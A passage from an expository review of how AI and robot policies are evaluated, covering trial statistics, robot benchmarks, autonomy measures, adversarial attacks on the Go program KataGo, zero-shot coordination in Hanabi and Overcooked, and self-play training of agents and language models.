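Here n is the number of trials and z is 1.96. For 8 successes in 20 trials, the interval runs from 22% to 61%, which is too wide to tell whether the robot succeeds more often than it fails.

More trials narrow the interval, but slowly. At the same 40%, 100 trials give an interval of 31% to 50%, and 400 trials give 35% to 45%. At six minutes a trial, 400 trials would take 40 hours for one policy on one task.

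Comparing two policies is harder still. If two equally good policies each succeed half the time, their scores over 20 trials will differ by four or more successes about one time in four. A result of 12 out of 20 for a new method and 8 out of 20 for the old one is therefore weak evidence that the new method is better. Large effects are easier to establish. Tang and colleagues' trained model succeeded in 18 of 30 real trials, which gives an interval of 42% to 75% for its success rate. Their control succeeded in none of 30, which gives an interval of 0% to 11%. There is little doubt that the training helped, but the trained model's reliability is still uncertain.

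*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* uses five real runs for each policy, task and type of change. Three successes in five would give a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 88% for the success rate. Pooling the nine tasks gives 45 runs and a more precise estimate, but of the average success rate across tasks rather than the rate on any one of them.

The interval accounts only for luck within the kind of trial the researchers ran. If all 20 trials used one white bowl on one table, even 20 successes would not show how well the arm handles glass bowls. To show competence, researchers need to vary the trials as well as run many of them.

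### Changing the object, the room and the robot

Robotics labs used to try to make tests fair by standardising everything, placing the same objects on the same marks under the same lights. Such tests are easy to repeat but leave out most of what a robot would meet outside the lab. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) standardised almost nothing except the robot, a single type of arm that many universities own.

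In Atreya and colleagues' system, an evaluator arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which policies they are. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100 and picks the better one. The system ranks policies by fitting a strength θ to each. In the simplest version, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an evaluator prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(θA − θB)), so a lead of 1 means winning about 73% of comparisons. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of each type of task, because a task that both policies fail gives little evidence of which is stronger.

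RoboArena ranked seven policies using 612 comparisons collected at seven universities. To check the ranking, it also ran every policy on every task that the evaluators had chosen. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the one from these exhaustive runs than a conventional fixed test's ranking was. However, a ranking only compares policies with each other, so a policy can come first and still fail most of the tasks people give it.

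Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *RoboColosseum* to several robot bodies and to places outside laboratories. Between September and October 2026 they ran 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. They compared five specialised robot policies and three general AI agents, none of which had been trained on the specific tasks. The general agents did about as well as the specialised policies, but none of the eight completed tasks reliably.

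A second track measured how well the specialised policies learn. Each policy received the same 100 human demonstrations per task for 20 tasks, five on each of four robot bodies. The demonstrations came from the same robot and place as the test, so the results are better evidence of how well the policies learn new tasks than of how well they cope with new rooms. On the humanoid, every policy had a success rate of zero across the five tasks, although average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%.

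Rankings also changed from one body to another. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement, was only 0.24. Researchers trained a separate version of each model for each body, so this finding is about method transfer. The method that works best on one robot is often not the best on another. A policy's rank without task-specific training also did not predict its rank after the 100 demonstrations.

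Simulators allow much more variety. Kim and colleagues' benchmark draws on more than 230,000 indoor scenes. By their count, the older BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark has 50 scenes and 1,000 household activities. The simulator also let them change one thing at a time. Brighter or dimmer lighting made little difference to π0.5, but covering the robot's wrist camera cut the success rate to 2%. An older model, π0, trailed π0.5 by 14 points with some wordings of an instruction and by less than one point with wordings common in its training data. The comparison of three simulators found that, on real robots, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout.

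How these benchmarks define success also matters. In Kim and colleagues' tests, "pick" means lifting an object by one centimetre, and "open" means opening a drawer or a door, such as a fridge's, by at least 15%. These definitions are reasonable for comparing policies, but someone who asked a robot to open the fridge would want the door opened wider.

### Hours between interventions

People who use robots in a factory or at home mostly want to know how long a robot can work before somebody has to help it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, treat this as a separate quality, autonomy, which they define by how much the robot depends on human help to do the task, recover from errors and keep operating. The simplest measure is the mean time between interventions, which is the hours of operation divided by the number of times a person had to step in.

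How often a person has to step in depends on how well the robot recovers from failures, as well as on its success rate on short tasks. Suppose a robot attempts 30 tasks an hour and succeeds at 95% of them. If every failure needs a person, someone has to step in every 40 minutes on average. If the robot can recover from nine in ten failures by itself, the average interval rises to six hours and 40 minutes, with the same success rate at the first attempt.

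Short tests also start afresh each time. RoboColosseum has up to 30 operators, who reset the scene between trials. Nobody does this in continuous work, so a dropped plate becomes part of the next task. Even if failures didn't affect later tasks, a robot with a 95% success rate would have only a 36% chance of completing 20 tasks in a row. A two-minute trial is also too short for a gripper to wear out or a camera to drift out of position.

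Kim and colleagues found a related problem within single trials. Policies sometimes completed the instructed task and then undid it before time ran out, for example by putting the object down again. A simulator that stops the trial at the first moment of success will record a success, even though a robot at work has to detect on its own that it has finished.

Showing that a robot can go a long time between interventions requires many hours of testing. If a robot runs for 100 hours without help, and interventions occur at a constant average rate, the 95% lower confidence limit on its mean time between interventions is only about 33 hours. The result also depends on what researchers count as help. Correcting the robot remotely is as much an intervention as walking over to it. An operator who holds back to keep the count low may also let an accident happen, so Gao and colleagues treat safety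 as a separate measure, to be read alongside autonomy.

### How efficiently a system learns

All these measures leave room for a system that does well because it has already practised almost everything. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is therefore a poor measure of intelligence, since a developer can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposes measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his formula is:

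efficiency = skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

He averages this over a range of tasks. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those in training. In the bowl example, the pretrained arm's 5,000 cup trials would go into the denominator along with its 100 bowl trials. AlphaZero's self-play games would lower its score in the same way, however well it plays.

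Chollet defines these quantities through the length of the shortest programs that could produce a given behaviour, which nobody can calculate in general. Outsiders also don't know how much experience has gone into a commercial AI model. So in practice he tests systems on puzzles meant to be new to them and easy for people.

The current version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar video games without instructions. Players have to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things, and they score higher by using fewer actions. People can solve all of the games. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model on the semi-private games. The scores differ by 37 points because they used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard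 harness, which the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness, which includes OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can quickly discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. This skill would be useful to a robot operating an unfamiliar machine, but the robot would also have to see the controls, reach them and press them without doing damage. ARC-AGI-3 involves no physical action. The model sends its choice to a program that carries it out exactly, and a bad move breaks nothing.

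## Do self-trained players stay strong against unfamiliar opponents and partners?

The smallest step of transfer keeps the game the same and changes only the other player. Since a self-trained policy has played only with copies of itself, playing with a stranger is a zero-shot test. The best Go programs easily beat people who play normally, but they can lose badly to opponents trained to find their weaknesses. In cooperative games, self-trained agents often do poorly even with strangers who are trying to help.

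### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program, and it learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played every training game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. A program's search normally uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary used KataGo's network instead, so the researchers had to be able to run that network on any position but did not need to see its weights.

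The adversary began with random weights, so the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, they switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It reached positions in which KataGo passed too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and this one exposed a much more serious weakness.

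The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games against it at ten million simulations a move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

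The adversary wins with what the researchers call a cyclic attack. It leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group. In Go, a player captures connected stones by filling every empty point next to them, and the adversary gradually does this to the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring, as a human player would, but for most of the game its network wrongly puts its chance of winning above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

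The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary is otherwise bad at Go and loses to amateurs. These results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Other researchers had argued that such circles should mostly disappear from games like Go once players are highly skilled.

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, and it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against such programs, and the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of its actual opponent's.

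People transferred the attack far more successfully. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including Tencent's FineArt, whose code is not public.

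### Three attempts at a defence

Such a flaw should be relatively easy to fix in Go, because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a person can explain the cyclic attack to a novice. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each defended program.

From December 2022, KataGo's developer defended against cyclic attacks by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which one was under way. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained that line of adversaries further, and a new version won 65% of games against the KataGo of December 2023 at 4,096 simulations a move. Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 simulations with a non-cyclic attack. KataGo needlessly gave up two stones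 in a place where it then had to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbade the capture. After the developer added examples of both attacks to the training, another cyclic adversary won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even at 65,536 simulations.

The researchers also ran an arms race of nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo until it resisted the latest adversary, with 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest in self-play, and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo rarely lost to adversaries from earlier rounds when it could search even a little, but the last adversary still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of KataGo's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096. The arms race therefore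 made KataGo harder to beat, at least for adversaries with little computing power.

Finally, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer suspected that this made it misjudge large groups. With enough search, the new program reached the level of top human players, but it lost 78% of its games to an adversary adapted to it.

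The defences failed because the programs learned to handle particular rings and not rings in general. The successful attacks varied the size of the ring, its position and the stones inside it. People barely notice these differences when defending, but each variation was enough to make the networks fail again. Defending against any fixed attack took little computation, so a large enough collection of attacks might still produce a secure program. Building that collection is difficult because, in the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that discusses the KataGo result, describes a possible shortcut called MADRID, which searches for situations where a policy fails and doesn't need to train an attacker.

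### Missing competence or a rare accident

Self-play may leave large parts of Go unexplored. Two copies of a strong player rarely make the strange moves that lead to a vulnerable ring, so the network gets almost no training in evaluating one. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because the flaw appears in many programs trained this way and persisted after the change of network. They also say that deep learning in general may be responsible.

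Experiments with KataGo suggest that too little practice is only part of the problem. KataGo eventually trained on many rings of stones and still misjudged new ones. So even if self-play covered every type of position, the network might not generalize well to new examples of each type.

But these failures seem to be very rare in ordinary use, so someone who uses KataGo to study normal games has little reason to worry. KataGo has been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals have played against it and used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses before they did. Finding the cyclic attack took unrestricted access to KataGo's network and as much computation as one powerful graphics processor can do in about six years.

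That is a fair defence of KataGo as a study tool but a weak one of its competence at Go, which also has to hold against deliberate attackers. The defence became weaker once the attack was public, because a good player can now learn the attack from game records and use it on programs whose networks no attacker has seen.

Ordinary testing would not have found the problem either. If a fatal position came up once in 100,000 normal games, a match of 1,000 games would have about a 1% chance of including one. So a program can have an accurate superhuman rating and still have an undetected weakness of this kind. In Go, only an opponent can steer the game into such a position, and few opponents would try. Physical settings produce odd situations without anyone intending them, so rare failures could matter more there, although the Go experiments give no estimate of how often they would occur.

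### Why partners are harder than opponents

The guarantee that protects an equilibrium player in two-player zero-sum games does not cover cooperation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simple game. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. They score nothing if they choose different levers and 1 point if they choose the same one, but matching on one particular lever scores only 0.9.

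In a game where two agents score only if they choose the same lever, nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Two copies of an agent that train together will settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time, which is a Nash equilibrium. A pair trained separately may settle on a different 1-point lever. When agents from different pairs play together, they choose the same lever only one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. Both would do better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, but agents trained by ordinary self-play never choose it because it scores less when the partner is a copy.

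The levers are an extreme case of a common problem. A cooperative game can have many equilibria, and one player's strategy from one equilibrium may not work with a partner's strategy from another. Drivers face the same kind of problem in choosing which side of the road to use, so it also matters for self-trained cars among human drivers.

Overestimating a partner is also riskier than overestimating an opponent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compare two small games in which an agent assumes that the human will play perfectly. In the competitive game, the agent plans for 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it plans for 8 points, but a human mistake leaves both players with 1, the worst possible result.

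### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it on a dish for 20 points. The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of three agents that practised with each other. Both kinds did very well with their training partners and much worse with a program that imitated human players.

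The agents had formed private conventions, habits that work only with a partner who shares them. One kitchen is a loop around a central counter. Self-trained agents usually relied on everyone going round it in one direction for each part of the job, and when a person came the other way, they kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agents used only the top of two pots. If the human started filling the bottom one, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top pot, which nobody was filling.

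As a remedy, the researchers collected about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a simple model to copy the players' moves. They then trained a new agent by reinforcement learning with this model as its partner. In most kitchens the agent practised in self-play first, because otherwise it tended to let the model do all the work.

Sixty people then each played five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both the self-play and population agents in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of those two in the other two kitchens. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but the researchers had left out 41 games, in many of which people were testing the agent's limits instead of cooperating. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of statistical significance.

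The advantage was also smaller with real people than with the imitation program, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. An agent can therefore get a respectable score with a human partner who does most of the adapting.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, each in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and they lose a life if they play a card out of order. A hint can also carry a hidden meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that uses "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card".

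Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods and paired them up. Cross-play, the score when separately trained agents play together, shows how much an agent relies on private codes developed in training.

| Training method | Average score with its own training partner | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
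| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods looked equally good when the agents played only with their training partners. In cross-play, where agents are paired with partners they didn't train with, the ordinary self-play agents nearly always failed. One agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second".

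Other-Play is a small change to self-play that makes such codes harder to form. Before each training game, the program randomly relabels the colours for each player, so one agent's blue may be its partner's red. The rules treat all colours alike, so relabelling doesn't change the game, but the agents can no longer rely on a special meaning for blue. In the lever game, Other-Play leads agents to the 0.9 lever. The method requires someone to specify in advance which parts of the game are interchangeable, which is easy for card colours and harder for most physical tasks.

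Twenty members of a board-game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and ran out of lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and ran out of lives in 85%. When the decks were the same, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in three. This is a clear improvement over self-play, but an earlier hand-written program had averaged about 15 points with people, and the Other-Play agents scored 22.07 with each other.

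Agents' scores with each other can overstate how well they will work with people. In the three-player results of *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), Other-Play agents averaged 23.98 with themselves and 17.36 in cross-play, but only 12.18 with Clone Bot, a program that imitates human players. Off-belief learning, whose basic version trains agents to use no conventions, scored higher with Clone Bot.

The agents in these cross-play tests all come from one laboratory's code, and may cooperate well only for that reason. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, checked this in another cooperative game, Yokai, using 11 versions of Other-Play with different networks and training details. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from different versions, so these differences had no clear effect. But all the agents had learned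 by Other-Play, unlike human partners.

### More varied partners

Another remedy is to train an agent with many partners, so that it cannot rely on one set of habits. Having many partners does not guarantee that they behave differently. Carroll and colleagues' three agents trained together, so they could develop shared conventions, and Hu and colleagues found that training a population of agents did not produce good cross-play in Hanabi either.

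*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) therefore trains partners with clashing conventions, then trains one agent to work with all of them. Of the four agents tested with 25 people in Overcooked, only this one scored above 3.25, the average people reached with an expert human partner. The difference was only narrowly significant, and the result comes from a single kitchen.

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that varying the kitchen as well might force agents to learn more general habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that this helps but is not enough. Their self-play agents, trained across thousands of randomly generated kitchens, still formed different conventions. In the loop-shaped kitchen, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

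The researchers then trained a new agent with six of these agents as partners, including early and half-trained versions so it would also meet unskilled partners. The new agent had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires some idea of what the partner will do. It learned to adjust to its partner's skill. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot, but with a weak partner, it was more likely to finish filling the other pot itself so that at least one soup got made.

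In tests with 73 people in two kitchens, this agent scored significantly higher than five others. It had never trained in either kitchen, though four of the others had. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. This is good evidence that self-play can help produce a useful partner if it supplies varied training partners and a separate agent learns to work with them.

Partners trained for the same reward may all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, where onion soup takes fewer moves. Every self-trained partner learns to make onion soup, even though their routes and habits differ. An agent that has practised only with these partners then spoils the soup of a person who wants to make tomato soup. Adding more onion-soup partners would not fix this,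 because the agent would still lack information about what people want.

Human data can supply some of that information, but it is usually scarce. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) uses a large set of human Hanabi games to build stand-ins for human partners, then tests how well other agents work with them. It finds that coordinating with human-like players is still difficult, and calls for methods that make better use of small amounts of human data.

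## Do skills learned through self-play carry over to other simulated tasks?

Unlike a new opponent, a new task changes the rules of a game, its goal, or both. Since 2017, researchers have tested agents trained through self-play on many such tasks in simulation. These agents usually do better than untrained ones, but how much better depends heavily on which control the researchers chose.

### Wrestlers in the wind

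Bansal and colleagues put a simulated humanoid that had learned sumo by self-play in the ring alone, replacing its observations of an opponent with zeros. They then pushed it towards the edge or the centre of the ring with wind, which it had never encountered in training. They compared it with an agent that had learned to walk without an opponent, counting how many steps each lasted before it fell or left the ring, up to a maximum of 500.

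In the lightest wind, the wrestler lasted 372 steps on average and the walker 179. In the strongest wind, three times as strong, they lasted 123 and 95. OpenAI's blog post announcing the work, *Competitive Self Play*, claims that walkers "would fall over immediately". That is an exaggeration, since the wind did not start until step 50 and the walker lasted about 45 more steps on average even in the strongest wind.

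With 200 trials at each strength, luck within the trials can't explain the difference. But the control makes it hard to credit self-play. The wrestler's early training rewarded it for standing near the middle of the ring, and then other wrestlers shoved it for thousands of rounds. The walker's training rewarded it for moving forward, which is a poor habit in a small ring. An agent trained alone to stand still while the simulator pushed it at random would be a fairer control, and it might have done just as well as the wrestler.

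In the same experiments, agents that trained for a long time against one opponent became good at beating it but did worse against opponents from other training runs. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained three policies together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid from this group clearly beat the best of three humanoids trained separately, but four-legged agents gained little from training together.

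Agents could overfit to the scene as well. In a simulated penalty shoot-out, kickers trained with the ball always in the same place learned a kick that worked only from there. When the initial positions of the ball and players varied widely from the beginning of training, the kickers never learned to kick. Starting with little variation and gradually adding more solved both problems.

### Hide-and-seek

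Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested self-play in a richer simulated world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers, with simple round bodies, moved around an area with walls, boxes and ramps. They could grab an object or lock it in place so that the other team could not move it. The hiders scored a point for every step in which no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, and the seekers scored the reverse. Neither team received any direct reward for using boxes or ramps. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game.

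At first the hiders only ran and the seekers only chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were dragging boxes together and locking them to make a fort. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to push a ramp against the fort and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders were locking the ramps far away before building. The researchers expected no further strategies, but by 380 million games the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp, step onto a nearby box and ride it to the fort. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

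This sequence depended on variety in the environment. When the researchers removed the walls and fixed the number, shape and starting position of the boxes, the agents went through only two stages.

To test whether the agents had learned anything useful for other tasks, the researchers trained them further on five new tasks. They compared the self-play agents with agents that started from random weights and agents pretrained by count-based exploration, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in.

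| Test | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both controls |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both controls |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both controls |
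| Object counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight and state how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, but slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents reused their networks' representations of objects and positions, but could not separate their building skill from the game in which they had learned it.

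In another experiment that supports this, they saved a policy from each of the six stages and trained each one on the new tasks. On the two building tasks, a policy from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well as later ones. Performance on lock and return, which relies on memory and navigation, improved with every stage, and the final policy did 20% better than the first. Performance on object counting was best with the first-stage policy and then got worse.

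Self-play helped on three of the five tasks, but the benefit was small relative to the amount of pretraining it required. The benefit was also uncertain, since most comparisons used only three training runs of each kind.

### One agent sets the task, another solves it

Hide-and-seek agents learned about boxes as a by-product of their game. Self-play can also train a useful skill directly, if someone can invent a contest that rewards it. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021) did this in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, for a simulated robot arm that rearranges objects on a table.

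Two policies, called Alice and Bob, control identical arms in separate copies of the same scene. Alice moves the objects around for a fixed time, and their final arrangement becomes the goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement and has to reproduce Alice's. Alice earns a point for setting a valid goal and five more if Bob fails to reach it. Bob earns a point for each object in the right position and five more when all of them are. Alice sets up to five goals per episode.

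The goals keep getting harder because Alice is rewarded only for goals that Bob can't yet reach. Every goal is also possible, since Alice has just reached it with the same kind of arm. Goals drawn at random wouldn't get harder as Bob improves. Scattering blocks over a table, for example, almost never produces a stack or a block held in the air.

Bob also learns by imitation. When Bob fails, the training program treats Alice's own movements as a demonstration of how to reach that goal. Bob's training then minimises a combined loss,

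L = L(reinforcement) + 0.5 × L(imitation),

where the imitation term is smaller the more likely Bob is to choose the movements that Alice chose. The program skips goals that Bob managed to reach, because Alice often arrives at a goal by accident and by a clumsy route. Without the imitation term, Bob failed completely on every held-out task. The contest supplied suitable goals, but in this experiment winning and losing alone did not teach Bob how to reach them.

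The researchers first tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking one or two blocks. Bob learned to do all four without ever training on these tasks as such. The controls had an easier test because they did train on them, by ordinary reinforcement learning. A control with no curriculum learned nothing. The researchers put considerable effort into designing curricula by hand, but even with all of them combined, a control never learned to lift or stack. This is stronger evidence for self-play than the wind test, although the researchers who designed the controls' curricula were also the ones proposing self-play.

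In a larger version, Bob trained with up to ten objects of many shapes. It was then tested on objects and goals that people had designed separately, such as a table setting, a small chess set and a row of dominoes. Bob achieved many of these goals without further training, but it still had difficulty catching a rolling ball, arranging curved pieces into a rainbow and stacking more than three blocks.

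Setting a table was a narrower task here than it is at home, because Bob received the exact target position and rotation of every object and had to move each one there. It did not have to determine where a fork goes. Everything happened in simulation, because Bob has to start from exactly the arrangement that Alice started from, which a simulator can restore instantly.

### Regret, or how to find tasks worth practising

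Alice chooses the goal but not the world. An environment designer is a program that chooses the world too, for instance by placing the walls of a maze. If the designer is rewarded simply when the learner fails, it can easily earn that reward by walling off the exit, but the learner gains nothing from practising in such a maze.

Regret avoids this. It is the best return that any policy could get in an environment, minus the return that the learner gets:

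regret(π, θ) = max over π′ of U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

Here θ stands for the settings of the environment, π is the learner's policy, π′ ranges over all possible policies, and U is the expected return. Suppose reaching the exit of a maze earns 1 point minus a time penalty. In an easy maze, the best possible score is 0.9 and the learner also gets 0.9, so its regret is 0. In a maze with no reachable exit, both scores are 0, so the regret is also 0. In a winding maze, the best possible score is 0.8 but the learner gets 0.1, so its regret is 0.7. A designer that maximises regret picks the winding maze. Once the learner has mastered it, the regret falls and the designer has to find a different maze.

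The best possible return is usually unknown, so the designer needs an estimate. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduces PAIRED, a method that trains a second agent, the antagonist, in the same environments and estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the learner's. The designer is trained to find environments where the antagonist succeeds and the learner does not, so success is known to be possible. However, if a maze is solvable but too hard for both agents, the estimated regret is zero and the designer gets no reward for choosing it.

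Alice's contest with Bob is a simple case of the same idea. If reaching a goal counts as 1 and missing it as 0, Alice always scores 1, so her return minus Bob's is 1 when Bob fails and 0 when he succeeds, a difference equal to her main reward divided by five.

The approach is still in use. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) mentions a recent system, SPADE, that uses a form of regret to develop programming-style tasks alongside a language model that solves them. But a designer can vary only the settings that people have given it, so one that places maze walls will never produce a slippery floor, however long it trains.

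### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a DeepMind experiment that focused on the range of possible tasks. It used XLand, a simulated 3D space in which a program generates both the terrain and the rules of multiplayer games. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in successive generations, and each new generation began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. The researchers judged agents by their scores across a set of evaluation tasks, including their weaker results, so that high scores in a few games could not make up for failure in others.

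The final agents could do a broad range of held-out tasks, and failed completely on only a small percentage, which people could not do either. This is much broader transfer than in hide-and-seek, where agents needed more training for each new task. However, the held-out tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks. The results show that the agents had not memorised particular games, but not how they would do in a world built by a different program.

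Later work has increasingly used language models, which can read a new game's rules and start playing with a great deal of knowledge from earlier training.

### Language models that play tic-tac-toe

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained small language models by self-play on three text games and tested them on mathematics and science questions. The games were tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards. One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. It was rewarded only according to the game's outcome, and the training included no mathematics problems.

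As a control, the researchers trained copies of the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The scores below are averages over eight tests, six of them in mathematics.

| Model | Before (%) | After imitating games (%) | After self-play (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
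| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

After self-play training, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.4% to 61.6% on problems from a 2023 American school math competition, and from 73.4% to 78.2% on MATH-500, a broader set. Playing an opponent that kept improving also helped. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5% but gained less on the reasoning tests. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model worse.

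Two groups have since rerun the method, with less impressive results. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran Liu and colleagues' code on Qwen3-4B-Base. After self-play, the model's score on the school competition fell from 50% to 45%. It reached about 71% on MATH-500, seven points below the original result, but gained 18 points on Minerva Math, more than in the original. Part of this disagreement is probably noise. Each competition question counts for 2.5 points, so the drop there amounts to two questions.

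Feng and colleagues argue that winning is too crude a reward, because a model can win with rules of thumb that are useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". They had GPT-4 rate how abstract the reasoning in each game was and how well it developed from turn to turn, then used the ratings to adjust the reward. The same model then scored 60% on the competition. This may be a better way to train, but it is weaker evidence for self-play because much of the guidance comes from GPT-4.

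Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, come closest to measuring what self-play itself adds. They had a language model write 26 new two-player games and a second model program each game independently from the same description, and they rejected any game on which the two versions disagreed. Together with the three original games, these gave 336 variants, of which 163 changed a game's rules or size and 173 changed only how a position was written down. A student model first imitated games that a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, had played against itself, then improved through its own self-play.

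Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 45.5% to 62.5% on the 13 tests after imitation, and to 64.9% after self-play, so self-play contributed 2.4 points of the 19.4-point gain. It added between 0.3 and 2.8 points for the other three models. When trained on only the three SPIRAL games, Mistral-Nemo ended at 42.9%, slightly below the 43.1% it started with.

These figures probably understate what self-play can do alone, because imitation training had already produced the easy gains. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, self-play applied directly to the original model beat imitation. The two results are compatible if both kinds of training mostly bring out the same improvement, so that whichever comes second adds little.

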